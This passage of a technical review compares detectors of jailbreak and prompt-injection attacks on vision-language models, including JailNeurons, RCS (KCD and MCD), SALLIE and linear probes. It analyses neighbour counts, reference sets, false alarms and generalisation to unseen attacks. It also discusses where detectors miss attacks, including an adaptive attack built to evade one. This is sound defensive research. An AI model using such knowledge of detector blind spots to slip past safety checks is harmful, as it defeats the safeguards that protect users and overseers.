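(1 − m) ⊙ o

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate. A mask value of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the coordinate's value. The model's parameters stay fixed while 200 steps of gradient-based optimisation adjust the mask to minimise

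λ Σ mⱼ + L("Sorry")

L("Sorry") is small when the model is likely to answer "Sorry". The other term penalises masking, so the method should find a small set of coordinates whose removal turns a harmful answer into a refusal. Gan and colleagues keep the coordinates whose mask value exceeds a cut-off τ, which is 0.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.2 for Janus-Pro. With the default λ of 0.1, they keep fewer than 2% of coordinates.

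The method repeats this selection at evenly spaced layers, every fifth one in LLaVA. The selected coordinates from these layers form one list, and a linear SVM learns from a few hundred examples to separate attacks from harmless inputs. At detection time, the detector reads the selected coordinates in a single pass, without masking, and applies the SVM.

Masking the selected coordinates in a single LLaVA layer raised the probability of "Sorry" on successful attacks from almost 0 to between 0.25 and 0.46. Masking five times as many random coordinates left it at 0.005 or less. The increase is less surprising because the optimisation aims for this effect. Results on JAMLLM, an attack that optimises an image's pixels, are better evidence. Masking coordinates that Gan and colleagues had found using only JailBreakV-28K raised the probability of "Sorry" on JAMLLM attacks to between 0.18 and 0.30,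 so part of what they found carries over to a different attack technique.

The selection also improves detection, mostly by avoiding false alarms on text. All three versions below learned from JailBreakV-28K attacks and harmless MM-Vet questions on LLaVA:

| Input to the classifier | JAMLLM attacks caught | Harmless text prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected coordinates | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| All coordinates | 87.4% | 44.2% |
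| PCA | 77.5% | 62.6% |

The low false positive rate depends on the harmless training data. When Gan and colleagues replaced MM-Vet with MM-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images, the detector flagged 35% of harmless text prompts. Even with MM-Vet, it flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 39% of those in OR-Bench. Both datasets include harmless prompts that sound harmful, and Gan and colleagues regard them as stress tests rather than typical use.

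They also tried an attack designed to evade the detector, which optimises an image to produce a harmful answer while keeping the selected coordinates close to their original values. The detector still caught 90.3% of these attacks. However, they chose the settings that most reduced the combined loss, not the ones that let the most attacks escape detection, so a stronger version may exist.

### Results on the same attacks

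Gan and colleagues ran several detectors on LLaVA-1.5 with thresholds that allowed at most 5% false alarms. The table gives the share of attacks caught:

| Detector | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JailNeurons, trained on JailBreakV-28K | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| JailNeurons, trained on FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| GradSafe | 86.2% | 74.2% | 53.4% |
| JailGuard | 67.6% | 53.2% | 71.0% |
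| HiddenDetect | 33.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

JailBreakV-28K includes FigStep-style images, so only JAMLLM is a new attack type for the version trained on it. The 94.2% is a strong result. The same version caught 85% of JAMLLM attacks on Janus-Pro, 94.5% on MiniGPT-4 and all of them on Qwen2-VL.

This depends heavily on varied training attacks. The version trained on FigStep caught fewer JailBreakV-28K and JAMLLM attacks than GradSafe, which had learned from no jailbreaks. This may be because training on FigStep selects mostly different coordinates. In LLaVA, 48% of the coordinates that Gan and colleagues found with JAMLLM were also found with JailBreakV-28K, but only 12% were found with FigStep.

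The JAMLLM figures may also be somewhat too high, because Gan and colleagues used the values of τ that did best across the six test collections, including JAMLLM. A developer facing a new attack couldn't tune τ this way. On Janus-Pro, the share of JAMLLM attacks caught fell from 85% at τ = 0.2 to 62% at 0.4 and 45% at 0.5, although Gan and colleagues describe the detector as robust to the choice of τ.

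HiddenDetect's results differ sharply from those in Jiang and colleagues' paper, where it clearly outperformed GradSafe and JailGuard. The two evaluations used different backbone versions and measures, but the selection of attacks probably matters as well. Gan and colleagues tested only attacks that had succeeded on the backbone, and these are the most likely to have suppressed the refusal signal that HiddenDetect relies on. This is a fair test of whether a detector adds protection, but a hard one for HiddenDetect. JailGuard's figures are less certain, because Gan and colleagues describe it as using a judge model, whereas Hua and colleagues implemented a different method.

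On the RCS benchmark, HiddenDetect, GradSafe and JailGuard all had a lower AUROC than KCD. Hua and colleagues did not test JailNeurons on that benchmark, and Gan and colleagues included neither KCD nor SALLIE in their comparison, so neither paper shows whether JailNeurons would beat a nearest-neighbour detector if both had the same training attacks.

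## How do the number of neighbours and the choice of reference examples change what is caught?

Building a nearest-neighbour detector involves choosing which labelled examples to store and how many of the nearest ones, k, to use when classifying each new input. When k is low, a few stored examples can change the detector's decision, which helps if they show a new attack but causes errors if they are mislabelled.

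### Wrong labels, small pockets and coarse scores

Suppose 5% of the stored examples in a harmless region are randomly mislabelled, and a harmless input arrives in the middle of that region. A detector that takes a majority vote of the k nearest examples flags the input 5% of the time when k = 1. When k = 3, at least two of the three neighbours must be mislabelled for the input to be flagged, which happens 0.7% of the time. When k = 11, at least six must be mislabelled, which happens about 6 times in a million.

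This calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent, but in attack collections they often come in groups. MM-SafetyBench, for example, counts hundreds of mild questions about law, money and health as attacks. If a developer stores 100 of these questions alongside ordinary health questions, a new health question may have 50 close neighbours labelled harmful, and even k = 50 gives little protection. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Azov and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect their detectors.

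A high k has a different weakness, because it can blur out a small group of attacks. On the graph paper, the harmless examples lie around (1.5,1.5) and the harmful ones around (6.5,5.5). Suppose a new type of attack resembles harmless inputs and lands at (1,4). The developer then stores further examples of this attack, each 0.5 units from (1,4). KCD then gives the incoming attack these scores:

| Stored examples of the new attack | KCD score, k = 2 | KCD score, k = 3 |
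|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 1 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 0, KCD starts to catch the attack when the number of stored examples reaches k. Until then, the k-th harmful neighbour belongs to the distant group, and adding examples barely changes the score.

A small k also makes SALLIE's scores coarse, which limited Azov and colleagues when they tested text on SmolVLM2. They used k = 3 at 12 layers, so each text got 36 votes. They looked for a threshold that would flag at most 0.1% of the harmless validation texts, but found none. The best one was 0.973, which only a unanimous vote can reach, since 35 out of 36 is 0.972. More than 0.1% of the harmless texts must therefore have had only harmful neighbours at all 12 layers. Such texts get the same share of votes as an obvious attack, though their distances to the neighbours might distinguish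 them.

On the test data, this version caught 177 of 913 text attacks and flagged 12 of 600 harmless texts. A version with k = 11 neighbours caught 364 attacks and flagged one harmless text. It also used later layers and fewer dimensions, so k may explain only part of the improvement.

### From 3 neighbours to 50

The two papers use very different values of k, and the difference is even larger relative to the number of stored examples:

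| Detector | k | Stored examples | k as a share of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain distance in RCS's one-class test | 3 | 414 harmless | 0.7% |
| KCD | 50 | 1,000 per class | 5% |
| KCD, as reproduced by Azov and colleagues | 40 | 44,222 harmless, 19,706 harmful | 0.09% and 0.2% |
| SALLIE | 3 to 11 | 63,928 in total | 0.005% to 0.02% |

Azov and colleagues reproduce KCD with k = 40 instead of the original 50 and give no reason for the change. Although the two values are close, the reproduction is a much more local detector. To cover the same share of each class as the original, it would need a k of about 2,200 for harmless examples and 1,000 for harmful ones. Their comparison of SALLIE with KCD therefore tests KCD under conditions that Hua and colleagues never tried.

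The original method uses 50 neighbours, which is a lot compared with the size of some of its sources of reference examples. The DAN collection contributes 150 role-play prompts, so the 50th neighbour can be a third of the way through the collection when ranked by distance. A source with fewer than 50 examples can't supply all 50 neighbours, so the rest must come from other sources.

### What the tests of k measured

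Hua and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, k, from 10 to 100 at two layers each of LLaVA and InternVL3, with five runs per setting. Accuracy, F1 and AUROC stayed fairly stable once k reached about 50. They conclude that KCD is robust to the choice of k within a reasonable range, and they keep k at 50 to limit computation.

These are averages over the whole RCS test set. Most of its attacks come from sources missing from the reference set, so the averages give some evidence about new attacks. But they could hide a large change for one attack type. The test set has 900 harmful inputs, 150 of them FigStep images. If a different k lowered the share of FigStep images caught from 90% to 60%, the overall share caught would fall by only 5 percentage points, and an improvement on another attack could cancel that out. The experiment also doesn't vary how many examples of an attack are in the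 reference set, which matters to a developer who has just collected the first ten.

Azov and colleagues tried k = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Their sensitivity plot shows the average share of attacks missed at each k, with false alarms limited to 0.1%. Each point averages over five numbers of dimensions, seven layer ranges, and both text and images, or 70 combinations. Most of these are combinations that no developer would choose, and the average mixes text with images, although the best k often differed between them:

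| Backbone | Selected k, text | Selected k, images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3 | 3 | 11 |
| Phi-3.5 | 5 | 11 |
| SmolVLM2 | 11 | 9 |

Three of the six selected values are 11, the highest one they tried, so an even higher k might have done better.

The value of k chosen for text reflects performance on jailbreaks only, because all 1,326 harmful texts in the validation set are jailbreaks. In the test set, by contrast, 600 of the 913 harmful texts are prompt injections.

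The closest to a direct comparison on test data is between two versions of SALLIE on Phi-3.5. Both used the same layers for text, and each raised 3 false alarms out of 600. The version with three neighbours (k = 3) and 256 dimensions caught 529 of 913 attacks, while the version with five neighbours (k = 5) and 512 dimensions caught 600. This suggests that three neighbours were too few here, though some of the improvement may come from the additional dimensions.

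The two papers tested ranges of neighbour counts that don't overlap. SALLIE's majority vote among 3 to 11 neighbours corresponds to KCD with k between 2 and 6, and Hua and colleagues started at k = 10. KCD's stability above 50 neighbours therefore doesn't support SALLIE's much smaller values, and SALLIE's results don't show that 50 is too many.

### What the reference sets contain

RCS's reference set is balanced overall and SALLIE's is mostly harmless, but counting text and images separately changes the picture:

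| Reference set and input | Harmless | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections | Harmful share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RCS, text | 782 | 450 | 0 | 37% |
| RCS, images | 218 | 550 | 0 | 72% |
| SALLIE, text | 30,000 | 1,684 | 10,000 | 28% |
| SALLIE, images | 14,222 | 6,000 | 2,022 | 36% |

The reference images in RCS include 2.5 harmful examples for every harmless one. KCD measures the distance to the 50th nearest example of each kind. If an image's nearest neighbours are mostly other images, those 50 examples make up almost a quarter of the harmless images but only a tenth of the harmful ones. This makes the harmless distance longer and could cause false alarms on ordinary images. The learned projection may correct for this, since it rearranges the examples. Hua and colleagues report a single false positive rate for all harmless inputs, so their results don't show whether images are affected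 more than text.

A few large sources dominate SALLIE's reference set. Alpaca supplies 20,000 of the 30,000 harmless texts. The other 10,000 harmless texts and all 10,000 text injections come from the data used to develop PIShield, an earlier detector of prompt injections. Jailbreaks make up only 4% of all stored texts. All 6,000 image jailbreaks come from JailBreakV-28K, and the 2,022 image injections come from a benchmark for web agents.

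Having many examples from one source isn't necessarily a problem for a nearest-neighbour detector, because examples far from an input don't affect its score. But it does affect a trained component, so Azov and colleagues capped the number of examples per source when training KCD's projection, while still searching the full reference set for neighbours.

### When harmless examples outnumber harmful ones

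Take a region of the representation space where an input is equally typical of both classes. With equal numbers of stored examples, half of its neighbours should be harmful on average. With SALLIE's reference set, the expected share is only

19,706 / (44,222 + 19,706) = 31%

The expected share of harmful examples is 28% if the neighbours are all texts and 36% if they are all images. A threshold of one half is therefore stricter than it sounds. If the developer added another 20,000 harmless examples to this region in proportion to the existing ones, the overall expected share would fall from 31% to 23%. SALLIE would then miss more attacks at the same threshold, even with the same attacks and backbone.

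Imbalance also shifts KCD's score, because the k-th neighbour is farther away when a class has fewer examples. Under the density estimate that links KCD to the likelihood ratio, the two distances in such a region are related by

r_harmful / r_harmless ≈ (N_harmless / N_harmful)^(1/d)

where N is the number of stored examples of a class and d is the number of dimensions. For the reference set used in the reproduction, N_harmless / N_harmful is 2.24. In 10 dimensions, the harmful distance is 8% longer. If the harmless distance is 0.60, the harmful one is 0.65, and KCD's score is −0.05 instead of 0. In 256 dimensions, the difference is only 0.3%.

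KCD is still just as sensitive to imbalance in high dimensions, because real differences between harmful and harmless inputs also change the distances less there. In both detectors, the shift corresponds to a factor of 2.24 in the likelihood ratio.

Setting the threshold on validation data corrects for a uniform shift, but not for one that varies between regions, such as the shift caused by RCS's surplus of harmful images and harmless texts. A developer could give each harmful vote in SALLIE a weight of 2.24, or have KCD use the 90th harmless neighbour with the 40th harmful one. Either change would cancel the overall imbalance, but correcting by region would need separate weights for text and images, or for individual sources, which neither paper includes.

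### Which harmless examples to store

The number of harmless examples matters less than where they lie. On the graph paper, KCD with k = 3 gave the possible X-ray question at (2,9) a score of 2.2 and flagged it. Adding 100 everyday questions beside the existing harmless examples would hardly help, because the nearest would still be about 7 units away. Adding three harmless X-ray questions, each 0.5 units from the input, would lower the score to −5.3.

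The best evidence that the choice of examples matters in practice comes from the JailNeurons classifier, which flagged far more harmless text prompts when Gan and colleagues replaced MM-Vet with MM-Bench in its training data. Nobody has published a similar comparison for KCD or SALLIE. Azov and colleagues leave to future work a test that removes one source at a time.

Neither reference set includes a collection of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Hua and colleagues use XSTest, which contains such prompts, only for testing, and Azov and colleagues use its harmless half only for validation. This avoids evaluating a detector on its own reference examples, but it means that a question about how to kill a process on a computer may have AdvBench requests as its closest stored examples. A developer deploying a detector has no reason to leave these prompts out, as long as enough remain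 for testing.

### Ten examples of a new attack

Hua and colleagues used SafeMTData (Ren and colleagues, 2025) to test how quickly RCS adapts to a new attack. The dataset consists of conversations whose requests seem harmless at first and become more harmful over several turns. The researchers added between 0 and 50 of these conversations to the training data and tested on a fixed set of 100 others, with five runs for each number.

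Both KCD and MCD failed without any SafeMTData examples. The paper's appendix gives an accuracy of 11.2% but doesn't name the backbone. The test conversations are all attacks, so the detector missed nearly nine out of ten, even though it had 1,000 harmful examples of other types.

With 5 to 10 examples, detection improved greatly, with little or no loss of performance on the original test data. An earlier version of the paper by Hua and colleagues describes the improved detection as near-perfect, but the published version omits that phrase. Both detectors showed the same pattern on Qwen. The scales of the plots suggest that accuracy started at around 10% or less for KCD on LLaVA, and between about 15% and 25% for MCD on LLaVA and both detectors on Qwen.

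If this holds for other attacks, it would be very useful, because a developer could collect ten examples by hand within hours of noticing a new attack. But the harmless inputs in the test are single prompts from XSTest and FigTxt and questions about photos from VizWiz, with no conversations similar in length and structure to the attacks. The detector could therefore have learned to flag long conversations that become more specific with each turn, and many people ordinarily use chatbots this way. Testing it on harmless conversations about similar topics would show whether it had.

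### Where does KCD's improvement come from?

It's surprising that KCD improves with only 5 to 10 new examples, because it uses the 50th nearest harmful neighbour. Fewer than k new examples can't supply the k-th neighbour on their own.

Suppose a developer adds ten SafeMTData examples to the reference set and changes nothing else. For a new attack of this type, the ten examples become the ten nearest harmful neighbours. The 50th is then the example that used to be the 40th, and it belongs to an older attack type. If the older examples are evenly spread in 10 dimensions, the 40th is only 2% closer than the 50th:

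(40 / 50)^(1/10) = 0.98

The difference is even smaller in more dimensions. Hua and colleagues describe SafeMTData attacks as lying close to harmless inputs, so the older harmful examples should be comparatively far away. KCD's score would hardly change, and it would still miss the attack. The jump should instead come at around 50 examples. Even that might be too few, since KCD sets its threshold on a held-out part of the training data.

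The improvement must therefore come from something other than the neighbours themselves, most likely from retraining the projection with the new examples. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers trained a new projection for each number of examples, but it calls the conversations "training samples", and its general procedure is to train the projection on the training data. Retraining would also explain why MCD, which has no k, improved after about the same number of examples as KCD, since the projection is the main thing the two detectors share.

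Retraining may work because the separation penalty acts on the class averages, so it moves all harmful examples, including the new ones, in the same direction. Other SafeMTData attacks have similar hidden states and would move with them. These attacks could then be closer to the older harmful examples than to the harmless ones, so their 50th harmful neighbour would be near enough for detection even though it belongs to another attack type.

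Ten examples out of 2,010 are enough to influence the training. With batches of 64, about 27% of batches contain at least one of them, and the dataset penalty pairs it with every other example in the batch. But this penalty also pushes the new examples away from the older attacks, so the projection might not bring them together.

Two other explanations are possible:

- **A different score.** The formula for KCD uses the distance to the k-th neighbour, but the description of the experiments mentions the distances to the k nearest neighbours. If the code averaged them, ten close examples would account for a fifth of the average. With 40 harmful neighbours at a distance of 0.9 and ten at 0.3, the average would be 0.78. This seems less likely, because Azov and colleagues followed the released implementation and describe a k-th distance.
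- **A lower threshold.** The new examples could have changed the threshold. But if they had made it low enough to catch attacks that lie close to harmless inputs, false alarms should have increased, and performance on the original data held up.

If the projection is responsible, a developer who adds ten examples to KCD's reference set will gain little until they also retrain the network, and the results of training vary with the random seed. Hua and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by applying PCA before training, making the network smaller and using stronger regularisation. These changes either lowered performance or did not clearly improve stability, although dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped slightly.

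A simple experiment could test this explanation by keeping the original projection, adding the same ten examples, and comparing k = 3, k = 10 and k = 50. If the explanation is right, only the lower values should catch many of the new attacks.

MCD doesn't have this problem, because a cluster fitted to five examples counts as much as one fitted to 550. With so few examples, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage largely determines the cluster's shape, but the cluster's centre may already be about right. So MCD could adapt to a new attack even with the old projection.

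### The theoretical argument for a few examples

Hua and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the quick improvement. Their lemma applies to MCD and states how many examples, n, each harmful cluster needs for the estimated score to be within ε of the score that the true clusters would give:

n ≥ C · [(r + 1) / ε²] · log(2K / δ)

Here r is the rank of the cluster's covariance matrix, which is the number of directions in which its examples vary. K is the number of harmful clusters, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and C is a constant that depends on the data. The rank r matters most because a few examples are enough to describe an attack type if the projection compresses it into a few directions.

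As an illustration, they assume r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05:

n ≥ C · (3 / 0.25) · log(40) ≈ 44C

In the experiment, performance levelled off at between 5 and 15 examples, which corresponds to a C of about 0.1 to 0.3. The paper acknowledges that it didn't measure C. It worked out the value from this result, so the lemma doesn't predict that five examples are enough. If 100 examples had been necessary, a C of 2.3 would have fitted just as well. The paper also assumes r = 2 without measuring the rank for SafeMTData.

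The lemma has further gaps:

- **It covers only the middle of a cluster.** The guarantee applies to inputs within a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from the centre. Even in the favourable case of a Gaussian cluster with two directions, only 39% of the cluster's own members are that close.
- **The proof sketch doesn't match the result.** It bounds the error in a cluster's centre by a term proportional to √(256/n), where 256 is the number of dimensions after projection. To make that error small, n would have to grow with 256 and not with r. A tighter bound for clusters of low rank might fix this, but the sketch doesn't include one.
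- **It leaves out shrinkage.** MCD can't use a covariance matrix of rank 2 without shrinkage, and with five examples the shrinkage changes the matrix considerably.

The general idea is still reasonable, since fewer directions of variation make a cluster easier to estimate, but it doesn't explain KCD's result. That result depends on how many stored examples lie closer than the k-th neighbour, and k doesn't appear in the lemma.

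### How many examples would SALLIE need?

SALLIE has no projection to retrain, so new examples can help only by becoming neighbours. Azov and colleagues didn't test this, but their published settings allow an estimate. Suppose the stored examples of a new attack are the closest neighbours of an incoming attack at every layer, and all its other neighbours are harmless. The share of harmful neighbours then reaches the threshold with this many examples:

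| Backbone and input | k | Threshold | Examples needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3, text | 3 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 5 | 0.65 | 4 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 11 | 0.85 | 10 |
| Gemma-3, images | 11 | 0.95 | 11 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 11 | 0.06 | 1 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 9 | 0.96 | 9 |

These are minimums for one incoming attack. If an attack type takes many forms, a developer needs enough examples near each form. But the numbers are low, and SALLIE can use the new examples without training, so it may be easier to update than KCD.

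The same numbers apply to wrong labels. On Phi-3.5 images, one harmless example mislabelled as harmful can cause a false alarm for every harmless image close to it. Correctly labelled attacks that lie near harmless images have the same effect. This may partly explain why that version flagged 49 of 460 harmless images, including 22 of the 60 from LLaVA-Bench, a small collection of open-ended questions about pictures.

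Another version of SALLIE for Phi-3.5 images also used k = 11, but with a threshold of 0.68, 512 dimensions and a wider range of layers. By the same calculation, it would need eight stored examples of a new attack instead of one. It flagged none of the 460 harmless images and caught 630 of the 646 attacks, while the version with the low threshold caught all 646. For an attack type with only a few stored examples, the version with the higher threshold could miss many more than 16 attacks.

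## How well do the detectors catch attack types absent from the reference set?

RCS catches most attacks of the type that its developers kept out of its training data, but it also flags many harmless inputs. SALLIE catches anywhere from none to all of the attacks, depending on the backbone and the source of the attacks. To judge how well either detector would handle future attacks, a developer would need to know how new the test attacks were, and whether the detectors recognised harmful intent or just the style of the test collections.

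### Three meanings of "unseen"

An attack from a new dataset can use a technique that is already in the reference set. For example, a detector that stores FigStep-style images from JailbreakV-28K might receive a FigStep-style image from SafeBench.

The attack type can also be new, such as when a detector that stores only written jailbreaks receives an image with optimised pixels.

Finally, the harmful purpose can be new even if the technique isn't. For example, a detector whose reference examples all concern fraud and weapons may receive a request for help with stalking. Prompt injection, which aims to override an application's instructions, would also be a new purpose for a detector that stores only jailbreak examples.

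The tests of RCS and SALLIE include new datasets and some new attack types, but neither detector was tested on a harmful purpose deliberately left out of its reference set. Researchers could easily do this with JailbreakV-28K, which sorts its attacks into 16 scenarios, by removing one scenario from every part of the reference set and then testing on it.

### RCS with FigStep held out

Hua and colleagues trained their detectors on two of the three attack types in JailbreakV-28K, transferred text jailbreaks and query-related images, and kept the third, FigStep, for testing. The 900 harmful test inputs come from four sources:

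| Test source | Harmful inputs | What is new |
|---|---:|---|
| FigTxt, text prompts | 350 | The dataset |
| XSTest, text prompts | 200 | The dataset |
| VAE, images with optimised pixels | 200 | The attack type |
| FigStep images from JailbreakV-28K | 150 | The attack type |

The text prompts count as a known type here because the training data contains plain harmful requests from AdvBench. That leaves 350 test inputs (39%) that use a new technique.

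Even those attacks may be less new to the detectors than they look. The query-related images in MM-SafetyBench include lettering, and if those in JailbreakV-28K do too, the detectors had already been given images containing harmful text before the FigStep test. The VAE attacks may be detectable from the written request alone. Qwen refused most of them even after JailGuard had altered the images, which suggests that many of the written requests are openly harmful.

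The table below gives averages over 20 training runs for KCD and MCD. For each backbone, it uses whichever of the three selected layers had the highest AUROC:

| Backbone | Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | FPR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA | KCD, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA | MCD, layer 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA | HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | KCD, layer 21 | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
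| Qwen2.5-VL | MCD, layer 22 | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| InternVL3 | KCD, layer 20 | 0.930 | 97.0% | 21.6% |
| InternVL3 | MCD, layer 21 | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |
| InternVL3 | HiddenDetect | 0.759 | 68.7% | 57.1% |

On LLaVA, MCD misses 3% of attacks and HiddenDetect misses 20%, with similar false positive rates.

HiddenDetect's error rates on the other two backbones are less reliable because they don't match the reported accuracy. The sources listed for the test add up to 900 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs, close to the 1:1 ratio that Hua and colleagues describe, so accuracy should be roughly the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs let through. For InternVL3, the reported rates imply an accuracy of 55%, but the paper gives 62.5%. For Qwen, the gap is about 3 percentage points.

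This comparison mainly shows the value of labelled attacks. KCD and MCD learn from 1,000 harmful examples, whereas HiddenDetect uses a handful of prompts to choose its layers. A linear classifier trained on the same hidden states and the same 2,000 examples would be a more informative baseline. Without one, the main comparison can't show how much of the performance comes from contrastive scoring.

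### How many of the new attacks did RCS catch?

The overall results give only a minimum for how many FigStep images RCS caught. On LLaVA, KCD missed 5.9% of the 900 attacks, or about 53. Even if all 53 were FigStep images, KCD would still have caught 97 of the 150 FigStep images, or 65%. MCD missed about 25 attacks, so it caught at least 83% of the FigStep images. On Qwen and InternVL3, the minimums are between 71% and 89%.

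A detector that flagged every image would catch all the FigStep attacks, so false alarms matter too. KCD flagged about 101 of the 1,000 harmless inputs on LLaVA. Even if all of these came from VizWiz, the only source of harmless test images, KCD would have flagged 22% of those 450 images. By the same calculation, MCD would have flagged at most 34%. So both detectors must be distinguishing most FigStep images from most VizWiz photos.

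AUROC gives a similar minimum without depending on the threshold. It is an average over all harmful inputs, so the overall figure is the weighted average of the figures for each source. If KCD had ranked the other 750 attacks perfectly, its AUROC on FigStep would be

(0.977 × 900 − 750) / 150 = 0.86

Any mistakes on the other attacks would make the FigStep figure higher. For MCD, the minimum is 0.92.

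This is good evidence that RCS can catch an attack type missing from its reference set, but it may not catch others. Both detectors missed most of the SafeMTData conversations until they had a few examples. FigStep images may be easier to catch because they look very different from ordinary photos.

### SALLIE's misses by source

Azov and colleagues break down SALLIE's misses by attack source for two backbones. The versions here use the settings selected for each backbone:

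| Test source | Attacks | What is new | Missed, Gemma-3 | Missed, Phi-3.5 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Astra, image injections | 140 | Dataset and image layout | 100% | 0% |
| VPI-Bench, image injections | 306 | Dataset | 1% | 0% |
| FigStep, image jailbreaks | 200 | Dataset, possibly attack type | 24% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT, text jailbreaks | 313 | Dataset, possibly attack type | 20% | 39% |
| BoolQ, text injections | 200 | Examples | 17% | 20% |
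| Dolly, text injections | 200 | Examples | 13% | 44% |
| HotelReview, text injections | 200 | Examples | 45% | 32% |

It is unclear whether FigStep is a new attack type for SALLIE. The reference set has 6,000 images from JailbreakV-28K, but Azov and colleagues don't specify which of that dataset's attack types they used. It is also unclear whether StrongREJECT counts as new, because it is a collection of forbidden requests, whereas most of the text jailbreaks in the reference set are role-play prompts.

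The text injections are the least new attacks, since they come from the same PIShield data as the 10,000 text injections in the reference set, though the individual examples are different. Yet SALLIE missed 32% of them on Phi-3.5, while it caught all the Astra images. An attack's novelty therefore doesn't predict well whether SALLIE will catch it.

The type of harmless input may matter more. Azov and colleagues tested the text injections alongside harmless versions of the same tasks, so a detector couldn't identify the attacks by recognising the task. But the harmless images came from general collections of questions about images, so a detector could tell them from the attacks by their appearance or accompanying text.

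On SmolVLM2, the weakest backbone, SALLIE missed all 200 FigStep images, 59% of the image injections and 76% of the text injections.

### Why did Gemma-3 miss every Astra image?

Azov and colleagues created the Astra images by typesetting injection prompts on a plain canvas with a monospaced font, a header band and one of eight colour schemes. They supplied the application's instructions and tool descriptions as ordinary text. No image in the reference set uses this layout, so they regard the test as measuring how well the detectors generalise to a new way of presenting text.

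SALLIE's threshold can explain part of the gap between the two backbones. For images on Gemma-3, SALLIE collects 11 votes at each of 17 layers, or 187 votes, and flags the input only if about 178 are harmful. An Astra image could receive 170 harmful votes and still go undetected. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE collects 88 votes and needs five or six harmful ones. Gemma-3's hidden states may therefore contain signs of the attack even when SALLIE misses it.

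Phi-3.5's success doesn't depend entirely on its low threshold, though. The version with a threshold of 0.68 missed only 16 image attacks. Even if all 16 were Astra images, it would have caught 124 of the 140 Astra images, or 89%.

Azov and colleagues also tested Gemma-4-E2B-it, a newer Google model that they hadn't used to select SALLIE's settings. With only the threshold adjusted, SALLIE caught 623 of the 646 image attacks and flagged 3 of the 460 harmless images. Even if all 23 missed attacks were Astra images, it caught at least 117 Astra images, or 84%. The complete failure on Gemma-3 seems to be specific to that model and its settings.

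It's less clear what SALLIE recognises in these images. None of the harmless images used Astra's layout, and their accompanying text also differed from that of the attacks. EEG-Defender, a detector that reads only text, caught all the FigStep attacks and 91% of the image injections. It also flagged 53% of the harmless image inputs, too many for practical use, but it flagged attacks much more often, so the accompanying text alone must distinguish some attacks from harmless inputs. Harmless text typeset in the Astra layout, with the same tool descriptions, would be a better control.

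### Known attack types can still cause trouble

A new dataset can be difficult even without a new image layout. SALLIE missed 4% of the text jailbreaks in the validation data on Gemma-3 and 3% on Phi-3.5. With the same thresholds, it missed 20% of the StrongREJECT prompts on Gemma-3 and 39% on Phi-3.5. Azov and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the validation data, so some increase was likely, but its size suggests that StrongREJECT also differs from the validation attacks.

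They also ran KCD on the same data with SALLIE's full reference set. On Gemma-3, KCD caught all the FigStep attacks and 85% of the image injections, compared with 76% and 68% for SALLIE. However, KCD flagged 34% of the harmless images, while SALLIE flagged none. On Phi-3.5, KCD caught nearly all the image attacks and text injections but flagged 32% of the harmless texts, compared with 0.5% for SALLIE. Because the false positive rates differ so much, the results don't show which detector generalises better to new attacks.

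Azov and colleagues name a leave-one-source-out test as future work. It would remove each source from the reference set in turn and test the detector on that source. To measure performance on a new attack type, they would have to remove every source of that type, since similar attacks could otherwise remain in the reference set.

### Do probes recognise harm or wording?

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful prompts mostly learn trigger words and typical ways of phrasing an instruction.

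The experiments used only text prompts, run through seven models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe was a linear or similar SVM-type classifier using the last-token representation from the final layer. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

They then trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other collections. The results for three of the models were:

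| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts let through |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 29.5% | 34.2% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 11.9% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 21.0% | 36.2% | 87.6% |
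| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.5% | 6.9% | 94.8% |

These probes failed on what should be the easiest kind of unseen attack, since HarmBench and AdvBench mostly contain plain harmful requests, as do the training collections. The probes may have learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench mostly contain instructions, so a probe that learned this distinction would classify AdvBench as harmless.

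Using a different layer didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tried the first, middle and last layers of three models, and no probe caught more than 46% of AdvBench. Probes did about equally well on base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so safety training made little difference either.

These figures all depend on a fixed decision boundary, and the scores might still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, as they did for MCD without its projection on InternVL3. The results show that a developer couldn't use these probes unchanged on new data, but not that all information about harm had disappeared.

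### Harmful phrasing with harmless content

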